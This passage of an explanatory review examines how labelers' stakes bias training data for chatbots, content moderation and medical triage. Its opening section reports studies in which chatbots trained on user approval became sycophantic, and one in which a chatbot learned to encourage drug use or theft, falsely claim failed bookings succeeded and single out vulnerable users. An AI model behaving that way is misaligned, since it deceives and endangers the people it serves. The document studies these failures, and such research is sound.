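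In a quarrel, a chatbot may be able to learn the other person's side only by asking a follow-up question. A model that asks fewer is more likely to accept the user's account, although Han and colleagues did not test whether its relationship advice became more one-sided. Messages containing "bye" were about twice as likely as average to receive a heart, and their share rose from 0.7 percent to 2.8 percent in the version with the heaviest weight on hearts. This change of style is easier to attribute to users' approval than the drop in safety is, because an unrelated extra goal is unlikely to have taught the model to copy how people end a friendly chat. The same version's helpfulness score, from a model trained on expert annotators' choices, fell by 16 percent.

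*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports a similar problem with thumbs ratings in another production chatbot. Its developers found that users typically gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when people exchange thanks and good wishes, so a model trained to predict thumbs rewarded flattery. After a failed experiment, they stopped using these predictions as a direct reward for reinforcement learning and used them only to help rank candidate answers. Some of the flattery in thumbs data therefore comes from when people click, regardless of whom an error harms.

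An earlier study shows how far such training can go when users approve of harmful answers. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from simulated users played by other language models. In each round, the chatbot talked with the users, they gave it positive or negative feedback, and the researchers updated it to produce more of what the users had liked. They used four settings:

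- In therapy-style conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, steal or commit violence, and rewarded encouragement.
- In booking conversations, the chatbot's booking tool failed, but users could not see the error and disliked hearing about it.
- In conversations about a decision, users were unsure whether to try something harmful. If they did, they had a good experience at first and gave higher ratings.
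- In political conversations, users rewarded agreement with their views.

The chatbot had been through safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all of these conversations. Within a few rounds, it began to encourage harmful plans, claim that failed bookings had succeeded and leave out the risks of a bad decision. It also learned to treat users differently. When only 2 percent of the therapy users rewarded encouragement, it encouraged those users and gave the rest appropriate advice. Average scores would hardly reveal such behaviour, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change.

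The remedies the researchers tried only partly worked. They mixed ordinary safety data into the training, up to 75 percent of the total. This improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests but barely reduced its harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. They also used another language model to remove conversations in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about its failures and instead learned to talk users out of their trips.

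Most of the harm in Williams and colleagues' simulations would reach the user later. Someone who takes the drug or turns up without a ticket is harmed by the bad advice and might rate it very differently the next day. Theft and violence would hurt other people, and a successful thief might remain satisfied with the advice. In the therapy setting, they group both kinds of harm together, and they simulated users' ratings but not the effects on victims.

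The simulated users rewarded harmful answers because the researchers designed them to, so the study can't show how often real people would do the same. But it shows that a model can learn very harmful behaviour from skewed ratings, even when they come from a small minority of users. The researchers repeated the main result with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. Meta's test seems to be the closest later experiment with real users, and it found chatbots that were friendlier and asked fewer questions, not deceptive ones. But Meta also rewarded helpfulness and safety, and it wasn't looking for behaviour aimed at a few vulnerable people.

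### Agreement from earlier training

Chatbots would probably side with their users to some extent even if users had never rated responses thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Yang and colleagues traced sycophancy through the training of three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage. The table gives average scores on four of the ELEPHANT measures of how far a model validates users, avoids direct guidance and accepts their premises. A higher score means more sycophancy.

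| Model | After learning to predict text | After training on example answers | After training on preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

Nearly all of the increase came from the example answers. Across these and two other tests of sycophancy, training on preferences raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The other five showed no increase, even though the chosen answers in all three models' preference data leaned further towards sycophancy than the rejected ones, by a measure based on the models' internal activity.

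Human raters may still be partly responsible. Larger models wrote many of the example answers, and developers had trained those models on preferences, so raters may have influenced the answers indirectly. The study also covers published preference datasets, not the live thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of people asking about their own lives.

A developer can create the same bias without human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model grade answers according to values they expected would make it favour sycophantic ones, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, and trained a small Llama model on the grades. This raised inappropriate agreement by about three percentage points compared with training that played the same values down. Randomly chosen values had no consistent effect. The grader had no personal stake in the advice, so the extra agreement came from the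 values it applied.

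## Labels for content moderation

Suppose a social media company must decide whether to remove a post that mocks a named woman. If the post is a joke between friends, removing it is a false alarm, and the author loses the post and perhaps the account. If it is abuse, leaving it up is a miss, and the woman bears the harm. A hired labeler who judges the post for a training dataset loses almost nothing from either error. Like Anthropic's crowdworkers, labelers therefore have no personal reason to favor removing posts or leaving them up.

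Professional moderators, who make the live decisions, also suffer from reading abuse all day. They have to read a post before deciding on it, so this harm is the same whatever they decide and cancels out of the threshold formula. But if an employer audits a sample of decisions and penalizes moderators for the ones it considers wrong, the penalty depends on the decision and could shift the labels.

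### Asking for a fact or a verdict

The wording of the question can change labels even when nobody's stake changes. For *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues recruited 3,373 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They wrote a rule for each of four domains, and each rule banned three features. The last column of the table shows how many more violations people's labels implied, on average, when they judged only whether the features were present than when they judged whether the rule was broken.

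| Domain | What the rule banned | Extra violations |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing at an office or school | High skin exposure; text or graphics; short shorts or skirts | Under 8 points |
| School meals | High sugar content; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Dogs in an apartment building | Large size; poor grooming; aggressive appearance | 15 to 20 points |
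| Comments on a forum | Negative remarks about race, religion or similar traits; threats; obscene language | Under 8 points |

One group of participants never saw the rule and only said which features were present. The researchers counted an item as a violation whenever a participant reported at least one feature. Another group read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then said which features were present. Each domain had 2,000 items, and each item received 20 labels from each group.

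The two methods should logically give the same result, but the two groups' labels differed significantly for 37.8 percent of the meals and 3.5 percent of the comments. Among meals on which the people who judged only features disagreed with each other, the two groups' labels differed significantly for 63 percent.

Part of the gap could come from how violations were counted, because one careless "yes" to any of three questions was enough. However, people who had read the rule were also less likely to report 11 of the 12 individual features. Missing context does not explain the gap either. A third group was told the setting but not the rule, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, and their labels still differed significantly from those of the people who judged violations.

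Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that labelers see a wrong description as a mistake but worry that a wrong verdict could hurt someone. Labelers may therefore give more weight to false alarms when they judge whether a rule was violated, which would raise their threshold for finding a violation. The researchers did not measure these weights, so this is an interpretation.

No participant stood to lose a school lunch or a dog, or faced punishment under the rules, so the experiment concerns people's awareness of consequences rather than consequences they bore themselves. Asking only about features probably made participants think less about wrongful accusations, just as asking Anthropic's workers which reply was more harmful left out the drawbacks of a needless refusal.

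Balagopalan and colleagues also trained image and text classifiers on each kind of label and compared their outputs with the judgments of people who had read the rules. In all four domains, the classifiers trained on factual labels were less accurate and raised more false alarms. The loss of accuracy was similar to that from corrupting 20 to 40 percent of the training labels. Results for comments, the domain closest to moderation, varied more between training runs, and the loss of accuracy there was not always statistically significant.

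### Raters who have been targets

People who have suffered abuse may give more weight to the harm of missing a toxic comment. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) asked 17,280 people in the United States to rate 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, with five people rating each comment. After adjusting for other characteristics, they found that having been a target of toxic content multiplied the odds of calling a comment toxic by 1.48, while having witnessed such content multiplied them by 0.78. For example, if someone with neither experience called 30 percent of comments toxic, a similar person who had been a target would call 39 percent toxic, and one who had only been a witness would call 25 percent toxic.

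Kumar and colleagues suggest that people who have been targets of abuse may empathize with victims, while people who have witnessed it may become desensitized. Moderators witness abuse as part of their job, so they could come to label it more permissively.

However, past harassment does not give someone a stake in a random comment about a stranger, and they may simply have learned from it to recognize abuse. Participants also rated the comments before answering the questions about their experiences, so the rating may have influenced their answers. Some characteristics with no obvious link to the harm from missing a toxic comment mattered just as much. People who considered religion very important had 1.84 times the odds of calling a comment toxic, compared with people who considered it unimportant.

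Raters who belong to the group that a post attacks have something closer to a real stake in its label. If they bear more of the harm when moderation misses a toxic post, they should call more posts toxic than outsiders do. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) compared African American raters, LGBTQ raters and a control pool of people who were neither. Each pool gave five ratings to each of 25,500 news comments. The researchers had chosen two-thirds of the comments because they mentioned one of the two groups.

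The odds of calling a comment toxic were only about 4 percent higher in the LGBTQ pool than in the control pool, and the African American pool did not clearly differ from the control pool. The odds of calling a comment a threat were 22 percent higher in the LGBTQ pool and 40 percent higher in the African American pool. But African American raters were slightly less likely than the control pool to call a comment an insult.

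The two groups disagreed more over particular comments than these averages show. Four of the five control raters called a comment that expressed fear for the writer's gay relatives toxic, and none of the LGBTQ raters did. All five LGBTQ raters objected to a comment that called homosexuality a deviation from normal behaviour, and none of the control raters did.

The later study *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings of 6,822 posts about eight groups, with three raters from the targeted group and three outsiders for each post. Group members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5 percent of the posts, usually because the outsiders called a post toxic and the group's members did not. Outsiders were stricter about posts on Black people, LGBTQ people and women, but more lenient about posts on Asian people.

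The raters had to say whether a post would be toxic to the targeted group, so raters outside that group had to guess how its members would react and may have preferred to be cautious. Also, a language model wrote the posts, so they may have lacked the cues that help group members recognize real abuse.

*Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) reports almost no difference between white and non-white raters in part of a hate speech dataset from the University of California, Berkeley. Their average scores were 0.07 and 0.03, on a scale where individual scores had a standard deviation of about 2.3. But the scale already adjusts for how severely each person rates, which could remove a real difference between the two groups.

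Members of a targeted group can suffer from both missed abuse and wrongful removals, which may be why they are not consistently stricter. Goyal and colleagues cite earlier research which found that the Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, tended to give higher toxicity scores to comments in African American English. The research also found that it was more likely to label drag queens' harmless tweets toxic than tweets by known white supremacists. Someone whose friends lose posts this way has reason to care about both errors. In the threshold formula, both cost shares rise, so the threshold can move either way.

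Group members may also know more about what a post means, for example when a slur is used as a friendly greeting. That knowledge affects their estimate of harm, not their threshold. They may still disagree with each other. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) criticizes comparisons that treat a targeted group as uniform, and predicts low agreement within groups about posts that contain slurs.

Pooling can hide a group's view altogether. If only one of five raters belongs to the group that a comment targets, that person's rating wins a majority vote only if at least two of the others agree. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, built a system to estimate the missing view from data that Kumar and colleagues collected. One part predicts which group a comment targets, and another predicts how people with given backgrounds and opinions would rate it. The system predicted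 the targeted group's average rating with an error of 0.59 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.76 for a model that ignored who the raters were. They did not report whether targeted groups were stricter or more lenient than other raters. A developer could use such predictions to find disputed comments, or choose a jury of raters that includes more of the people affected.

### What classifiers learn from each group

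Goyal and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each pool's ratings. The table gives the probability that each classifier scored a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one.

| Test | Control raters | LGBTQ raters | African American raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic comments | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.972 |
| HateCheck, a hate speech test | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.709 |
| Civil Comments, real news comments | 0.903 | 0.869 | 0.914 |

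No pool of raters produced the best classifier on every test. The choice of raters clearly affected what the classifiers learned, but these figures cannot show whether any classifier became stricter, because they measure only how well it ranks comments. Adding the same amount to every comment's score would not change the figures.

Suvarna and colleagues trained copies of a Llama model on different labels and tested each copy against the judgments of targeted groups. Accuracy was 75.2 percent after training on the targeted groups' own labels, 72.3 percent after training on outsiders' labels, and 74.9 percent after training on a majority vote of both. The test had 669 posts, so the first model got about 19 more posts right than the second and two more than the third. The test also favours the first model, because the same kind of rater supplied both its training labels and the test labels.

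Kumar and colleagues kept an existing classifier, the Perspective API, and changed the score above which it hid a comment. With one threshold for everyone, its predictions of whether a participant wanted to see a comment were correct 37 percent of the time. Personal thresholds raised this to an average of 68 percent. Each person gave only 20 ratings, however, so some of the gain may come from fitting chance variation. Separate thresholds for LGBTQ participants and others brought no improvement, even though LGBTQ participants had 1.64 times the odds of other participants of calling a comment toxic.

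### Users, a platform's AI and its moderators

A platform can also take its labels from its users, its existing AI system or its professional moderators. *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) compares all three on ten real comments from AOL, a news site that uses OpenWeb's software for its comment sections. The comments included two examples each of violence, hate speech, sexually explicit content, personal attacks and doxxing (exposing someone's private information). In a survey, 863 registered users said whether each comment should stay up. The table orders the comments by the share of users who would keep them.

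| Comment | Users who would keep it | Platform's AI | Professional moderator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doxxing, first | 91% | Publish | Publish |
| Personal attack, first | 83% | Publish | Publish |
| Violence, first | 82% | Publish | Publish |
| Doxxing, second | 78% | Publish | Block |
| Sexually explicit, first | 67% | Publish | Block |
| Hate speech, first | 58% | Publish | Block |
| Personal attack, second | 56% | Hold | Block |
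| Violence, second | 51% | Hold | Block |
| Hate speech, second | 50% | Hold | Publish |
| Sexually explicit, second | 45% | Publish | Publish |

Users chose to keep the comment in 66 percent of their decisions, while the AI published seven of the ten comments and the moderators published five. A majority vote of the users would keep nine, including all five that the moderators blocked, and remove one that both the AI and the moderators published. Training on users' labels instead of moderators' could therefore produce a far more permissive classifier, although Barnoy did not train one.

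Users may be more permissive because they don't bear the harm of abuse aimed at someone else. If fear of losing their own comments also mattered, people who write comments should be the most permissive, but they would keep 64 percent of comments, compared with 68 percent among registered users with no recorded activity. This is weak evidence against that fear as a cause, since the two groups may differ in other ways.

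The users' reasons suggest both a high threshold for removal and disagreement about the facts. In 38 percent of decisions to keep a comment, users said it was not toxic. In another 35 percent, they said it was toxic, but not enough to justify removal, and in another 8 percent they appealed to free speech. Someone who labels a comment "toxic" therefore does not necessarily want a platform to remove it.

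Users agreed with the AI on 65 percent of decisions and with the moderators on 54 percent. However, two judges who each publish about two-thirds of comments would agree more than half the time by chance. The AI's decisions were also less final than the moderators', because it sent each comment it published to a moderator to check. A comment it wrongly published might stay up only until the moderator blocked it. A system with human checks can therefore use a higher threshold for blocking than one whose decisions are final.

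Barnoy suggests that the professionals were stricter because they answer to an institution that has to manage legal, safety and reputational risks. Their training in the platform's rules could also explain this, as could the fact that users saw each comment without the article or conversation around it. With only ten comments and one professional decision on each, the comparison cannot separate these explanations.

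### Audits that reward agreement

There is little direct evidence on how audits change moderators' labels. None of these researchers gave moderators different audit penalties and compared their decisions on the same posts, and Barnoy had no data on the penalties OpenWeb's moderators faced.

Suppose an employer penalizes a moderator equally for each decision that an auditor would reverse. Under the threshold model, the moderator does best to remove a post whenever the auditor is more likely than not to remove it. A moderator who knows the auditor's threshold will therefore adopt it, whether the auditor removes anything with more than a 10 percent chance of being abusive or waits for 50 percent. Audits can thus lead the moderator to weigh mistaken removals against missed abuse as the auditor does, instead of by how each error affects the moderator.

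Which decisions are audited also matters. Checking only posts that moderators left up makes removal the safer choice for them, while checking only removals that authors appeal makes leaving a post up safer. Moderators could change their decisions under either policy without changing their minds about any post.

Screening tests can have a milder effect of the same kind. Candidates for the study by Goyal and colleagues had to answer at least 75 percent of the screening questions correctly, and they saw an explanation when they got one wrong. The test may have made the pools more alike by teaching everyone the same standard. The researchers reduced this risk by leaving out ambiguous examples about the groups they were studying.

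### Meta's decision to accept more misses

A platform can also change the balance between mistaken removals and missed violations without asking its raters to weigh them differently. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would remove fewer posts from Facebook and Instagram. It estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. Meta would set a higher confidence threshold for automated removals and use its automated systems mainly to find illegal content and severe violations such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. For less severe violations, it would wait for someone to report the post. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called this a trade-off and said that the company would "catch less bad stuff".

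In its enforcement report for the first quarter of 2025, Meta said that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half since the previous quarter. On Facebook, bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07 percent of content views to 0.07–0.08 percent, and violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to about 0.09 percent. Meta attributed the rise in bullying and harassment to a burst of rule-breaking posts in March, and the rise in violent and graphic content partly to its effort to make fewer mistakes.

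Mistakes could plausibly fall a lot while misses rise only a little, because a higher threshold first stops the least certain removals, which are the most likely to be mistakes. But the figures do not show how many misses Meta accepted for each mistake it avoided. The figure for mistakes covers only the United States, while the others cover all of Facebook. Meta also relaxed its rules on hateful conduct at the same time, so a post that the new rules allow no longer counts as a miss, even if it hurts the same people as before.

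An average also doesn't show who bears the extra misses. A rise of 0.01 percentage points is one more view in every 10,000, but the harm from those views may fall mostly on a few people targeted by attacks.

Complaints reveal some of these costs better than others. Someone whose post is removed usually knows about the removal and can appeal. The people who would have read it seldom know they missed anything. The target of abuse can report a post, but only after finding it, and reporting it may bring more abuse. A woman whose address appears in a private group may not learn of the post until a stranger arrives at her door. Meta estimates how often people see violating posts from a sample of views, so its estimates can include such a post even if nobody complains. If a classifier were trained only on successful appeals and user reports, its training data would not show that leaving the post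 up was a mistake.

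## Medical triage, alarms and patient ratings

A triage nurse might send a man with mild chest pain to the waiting room. If he is having a heart attack, the nurse may have gone home before anyone finds out, and the triage record will show only that the nurse thought he could wait. Developers train triage systems on such records. The nurse doesn't face the patient's medical risk, which could lead to labels that understate urgency. But unlike most chatbot users, the nurse has a professional duty to the person at risk and may fear a lawsuit, which could lead to labels that overstate it.

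### Who pays for a wrong triage level

In most US emergency departments, nurses assign each arriving patient a level on the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), from I for people who need life-saving treatment at once to V for those who need the least care. They base the level on vital signs and on their judgment of how sick the patient is and how many kinds of test or treatment the patient will need.

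Under-triage is a miss: the nurse chooses a level that is not urgent enough, and the patient bears most of the harm through delayed treatment. Over-triage is a false alarm that moves the patient up the queue. That patient has little reason to complain, but others wait longer and the hospital uses up beds and staff time. The triage nurse works in the crowded department that results, but suffers none of the physical harm from either error.

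The largest study of these errors, *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023), covers 5.3 million adult visits to 21 hospitals in northern California between 2016 and 2020. The researchers wrote rules to infer the correct triage level from each patient's treatment. For example, a level III patient counted as under-triaged if they needed critical treatment, such as a ventilator, and as over-triaged if they used fewer than two kinds of resource. Clinicians reviewed 200 random records without seeing how the rules had classified them, and agreed with the rules in 96 percent of cases.

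By these rules, nurses under-triaged 3.3 percent of visits and over-triaged 28.9 percent. The low under-triage rate is weak evidence of caution, because nurses had few chances to under-triage anyone. The study's figures imply that only about 3 percent of patients needed critical treatment. Nurses placed 34 percent of the patients who needed critical treatment at level III or below, and about 17 percent of all other patients at level I or II.

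Under the standard model in signal detection theory, these figures imply that the nurses chose level I or II when the chance that a patient needed critical treatment was above roughly 4 or 5 percent, as if a miss were about 20 times as bad as a false alarm. They still missed a third of the critical patients because they could not distinguish them well enough from the rest ($d' \approx 1.4$). The threshold estimate is rough because pain or confusion can also justify an urgent level, and the threshold reflects the ESI's rules as well as the nurses' own priorities.

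Sax and colleagues also found that Black patients had an 18.5 percent higher risk of under-triage than white patients and a 4.6 percent higher risk of over-triage, after adjusting for other characteristics. If the only difference were that nurses used a higher threshold for Black patients, over-triage should have been lower for them. The higher risk of both errors suggests that nurses judged Black patients less accurately, and a model trained to copy those judgments could learn the same errors.

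Clinicians' own stakes can push their judgments in opposite directions. A clinician who overlooks a heart attack may be sued, whereas patients who wait an extra hour because someone else was over-triaged can rarely show who caused the delay. Ordering care mainly to avoid legal blame is called defensive medicine. Fear of liability gives clinicians more reason to avoid a miss, which lowers their threshold for treating a case as urgent and encourages over-triage. Frequent false alarms have the opposite effect, because each one interrupts staff and gives them more reason to expect the next to be false. The same nurse can face both pressures on one shift, so a developer has to measure which way the labels are biased.

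### Training on decisions or on outcomes

A developer can train a triage model to predict either the level the nurse chose or what later happened to the patient. *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* (2026) uses the nurse's level as the label. The researchers acknowledge that nurses' levels are an imperfect standard and aim only to reproduce routine decisions. They measure under-triage and over-triage relative to the nurse's level, so if the nurse sends a man with a heart attack to the waiting room, a model that agrees is scored as correct, and a model that would have sent him straight to a doctor is scored as over-triaging him.

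Outcomes can be misleading too. As *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) points out, a nurse is right to treat stroke-like symptoms as urgent even if tests later rule out a stroke and the patient goes home. Prompt treatment can also prevent the bad outcome that would have shown the nurse was right to hurry. Some outcomes, such as hospital admission, are decisions by other clinicians. If doctors admit patients partly because they fear being sued, a model trained to predict admissions learns the doctors' caution instead of the nurse's.

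Experienced clinicians can instead review the record and decide what the level should have been. *Improving Emergency Department ESI Acuity Assignment Using Machine Learning* (2020) compares the levels nurses assigned with the levels decided on review for 19,652 records. The table shows how much the apparent errors depend on the standard used to judge them.

| Standard for the correct level | Under-triage | Over-triage |
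|---|---|---|
| Rules based on treatment (Sax and colleagues) | 3.3% | 28.9% |
| Clinicians' review (*Improving Emergency Department ESI Acuity Assignment Using Machine Learning*) | 35.7% | 23.7% |

These are different groups of patients, and the last row would exaggerate nurses' errors if the reviewers concentrated on doubtful records. Even so, a developer who used only the treatment-based rules would conclude that nurses' errors mostly overstate urgency, while one who used only the clinicians' review would conclude that they mostly understate it. In the reviewed records, nurses had assigned level III to 71 percent of the patients who belonged at level II.

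The reviewed labels helped to train a model called KATE. *Applications of natural language processing at emergency department triage* reports that KATE scored 0.85 and nurses scored 0.75 on 729 records for which three experts had agreed on the level. These scores are areas under the curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The test favors KATE because it had learned from expert reviews of the same kind. Its developers also compared versions with and without the reviewed labels, but only five test patients belonged at level I. The 95 percent confidence intervals for accuracy on those five were 0 to 60 percent without the reviewed labels and 20 to 100 percent with them. These intervals are too wide to show whether better labels reduced the most dangerous misses.

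None of these studies trained one model on nurses' levels and another on outcomes for the same patients, which would be the clearest test of how much the choice of label matters. There is indirect evidence in *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, which cites several studies where models that predict outcomes identified high-risk patients more often than the ESI did. A model that copied nurses perfectly would miss the same high-risk patients they do, so outcome labels probably have an advantage. The advantage may be smaller than it looks, because a model trained on thousands of nurses' decisions can average out individual errors and do better than a typical nurse.

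Nurses in three emergency departments have already used a model trained on outcomes. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that estimates a patient's risk of critical care, emergency surgery and admission, and uses these risks to recommend a triage level, which nurses can overrule. After its introduction, the share of patients at levels IV and V rose from 23.9 to 35.4 percent, while the share at level III fell from 48.8 to 39.7 percent and the share at levels I and II fell from about 27 to 25 percent.

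If nurses had been over-triaging, a model based on outcomes should produce this kind of shift toward low-urgency levels. But the tool's caution also depends on the thresholds that turn risks into levels, which its designers chose. Having more patients at low-urgency levels is an improvement only if they belong there. The figures also come from a before-and-after comparison, and several of the researchers work for the vendor.

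Developers can also make a model more cautious than the nurses whose labels it learned from. *Development of a machine learning-based acuity score prediction model* describes a system for virtual care trained on about 2.5 million Canadian triage records and then tuned towards urgency. The system's score matched the nurse's in 47.4 percent of cases, was more urgent in 47.6 percent and was less urgent in 5 percent. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRS-Triage*, likewise penalize under-triage more heavily during training, and their model leaves uncertain cases to a person. The direction of such a model's errors is therefore weak evidence of what the nurses who supplied its labels had at stake.

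General-purpose language models make both errors even when no hospital has trained them for triage. *AcuityBench* (2026) found that they often over-triaged mild cases and still under-triaged some emergencies. Gemini 2.5 Pro under-triaged least but over-triaged relatively often, while GPT-5-mini over-triaged least and under-triaged more. Newer models have since overtaken both, but the results show that a model can miss emergencies whether it over-triages often or rarely.

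### Alerts that clinicians override

Hospital software warns doctors when a prescription looks dangerous, for example because the patient's kidneys cannot clear the drug. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. A needless alert wastes a few seconds of the doctor's time and some of their concentration, perhaps many times a day. If the doctor overrides a correct alert, the patient bears the physical harm.

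*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found that clinicians overrode between 46 and 96 percent of medication alerts. The share of overrides that reviewers considered appropriate ranged from 29 to 100 percent. How reliably an override indicates a false alarm can therefore vary widely between hospitals.

Alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys gave one of the worst results. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, doctors overrode 78 percent of 4,120 such alerts over three years. Reviewers checked 289 of the overrides and judged only 85 appropriate. If those were typical, doctors wrongly overrode about 550 of every 1,000 alerts, and a developer who labeled every overridden alert a false alarm would be wrong about seven times in ten.

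*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* examined 382 alerts for 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode. Reviewers judged only 28 of the alerts, or 7.3 percent, clinically relevant. At that rate, hiding 1,000 such alerts would spare doctors 927 needless interruptions but lose 73 useful warnings. Even if losing a useful warning were nine times as bad as a needless interruption, hiding all 1,000 would do more good than harm.

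Doctors override alerts for many reasons besides bearing only a small share of the harm. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* lists duplicate messages, known exceptions, bad timing and sound clinical decisions among them. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, repeated false alerts can lead clinicians to override alerts automatically and miss the true ones. The label on an alert then depends partly on how many useless alerts the doctor saw before it, which a model can't take into account if it only has data on the patient and the drug.

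The busiest doctors also supply a disproportionate share of the labels. In the kidney study, 40 of the 584 prescribers received almost half of the alerts and overrode 90.5 percent of them, while the others overrode 70 percent on average. These 40 may have had more alert fatigue, or they may have learned which alerts they could safely ignore. A model trained on everyone's responses would get much of its data from this small group and could hide alerts from colleagues who would have acted on them.

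Hiding an alert that a doctor would have ignored does no immediate harm. But once the software stops showing it, the hospital no longer collects the responses that might reveal a mistake. To continue checking the model, a hospital would have to keep showing a sample of the alerts it wants to hide, or find out what happened to the patients.

These override figures describe people, not models trained on their responses. The 2026 review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that such models, which learn how individual prescribers respond and suppress alerts accordingly, have proved feasible in single-site studies. Fewer interruptions would not show that a model hid the right alerts, because hiding every alert would reduce interruptions the most.

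### Caution and skill among radiologists

When a clinician makes many misses, the cause may be too little concern about them or too little skill in recognizing them. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, separated the two among radiologists who looked for pneumonia on chest X-rays. Their method has four steps:

1. Take 5.5 million X-rays from emergency departments for US veterans, where chance largely determines which radiologist reads which image. Each radiologist's patients should then be similar on average.
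2. Calculate each radiologist's diagnosis rate, which is the share of patients they diagnose with pneumonia, and miss rate, which is the share who leave without a diagnosis but receive one within ten days.
3. Compare the two rates. If radiologists were equally skilled and differed only in their thresholds, those who diagnosed more patients would miss fewer cases.
4. Fit a model in which each radiologist sees a noisy signal of the disease and chooses the threshold that best suits their own skill and the weight they give to each error.

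Radiologists who diagnosed more patients also missed more cases. Differences in skill can explain this, but differences in caution alone can't. Suppose two radiologists each see 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have pneumonia, and both diagnose anyone with more than a 13 percent chance of having it. The more skilled radiologist narrows the likely cases down to 100 patients, 90 of whom are ill, and misses 10 cases. The less skilled one narrows them down only to 300 patients, 75 of whom are ill, and misses 25. The second radiologist diagnoses three times as many people and still misses more cases, even though both give the same relative weight to missed cases and false diagnoses.

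Chan and colleagues estimated that the average radiologist treats a missed case as 6.71 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis. The ratio was 5.60 at the 10th percentile of radiologists and 7.91 at the 90th. Under the threshold formula, the average radiologist would diagnose pneumonia when its probability is above 13 percent, and those at the 10th and 90th percentiles would do so above 15 and 11 percent, respectively. Radiologists varied more in skill than in this ratio. The correlation between a radiologist's signal and the patient's true condition was 0.76 at the 10th percentile and 0.93 at the 90th, and differences in skill explained 78 percent of the variation in patients' outcomes.

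A developer who trains a model on radiologists' diagnoses might take a high diagnosis rate as a sign of excessive caution and correct those radiologists' labels towards fewer diagnoses. In the example, that would leave the less skilled radiologist with even more missed cases. Chan and colleagues found that making all radiologists diagnose at the same rate could leave patients worse off, while improving accuracy could bring much larger gains. They studied radiologists' decisions but did not train a diagnostic system on them.

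The ratio of 6.71 combines how bad each error is with how much of that harm the radiologists take into account, whether out of duty, sympathy or fear of a lawsuit, so it doesn't measure what share of the harm they bear, either. The average radiologist would be slightly too reluctant to diagnose if a miss were really nine times as bad as a needless diagnosis, and slightly too willing if it were four times as bad. The exact figure also depends on the fitted model's assumptions, because skill and preferences can only partly be inferred from diagnosis and miss rates alone.

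Even with better follow-up, a training set based on later outcomes would reveal a radiologist's missed pneumonia cases far more reliably than false alarms. Untreated patients with pneumonia develop clear symptoms, but once someone has taken antibiotics, it is often impossible to tell whether they ever had it.

### Patients who rate their doctors

Patients who ask for antibiotics they don't need bear only some of the resulting harm. Most acute respiratory infections are viral, so antibiotics usually don't help, but a patient who leaves without a prescription may feel dismissed. Unnecessary antibiotics can give the patient stomach trouble or an allergic reaction, and they encourage resistant bacteria that can harm anyone.

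Two studies of online visits compared patients' ratings with what the doctor prescribed. Martinez and colleagues at the Cleveland Clinic studied 8,437 visits for respiratory infections in 2018, and Healthcare Dive reported their results. *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice* (Kambam, Salehian and colleagues, 2024) covered 47,695 rated visits for colds and bronchitis, none of which called for antibiotics. The table shows how often patients gave the highest rating.

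| Prescription | 2018 study | 2024 study |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 92.4% |
| A drug other than an antibiotic | 86% | 95.6% |
| An antibiotic | 91% | 97.7% |

Patients also give higher ratings when the doctor prescribes something other than an antibiotic, such as a cough medicine or nasal spray, than when they get no prescription. The gap is 14 percentage points in the 2018 study, compared with 19 for antibiotics, and 3.2 points in the 2024 study, compared with 5.3. Patients seem to value leaving with some treatment, and another drug can partly satisfy them without adding to antibiotic resistance.

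Sicker patients may be more grateful and also more likely to receive a drug. Kambam and colleagues adjusted for the diagnosis, the length of the visit and characteristics of the doctor and patient, and still found that the odds of a five-star rating were 2.56 times as high with an antibiotic as with no prescription. They had no measure of what patients had hoped for, which may matter a great deal. *Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome?* reports that, among people who saw a doctor about a cough, only those who had hoped for antibiotics were less satisfied without them.

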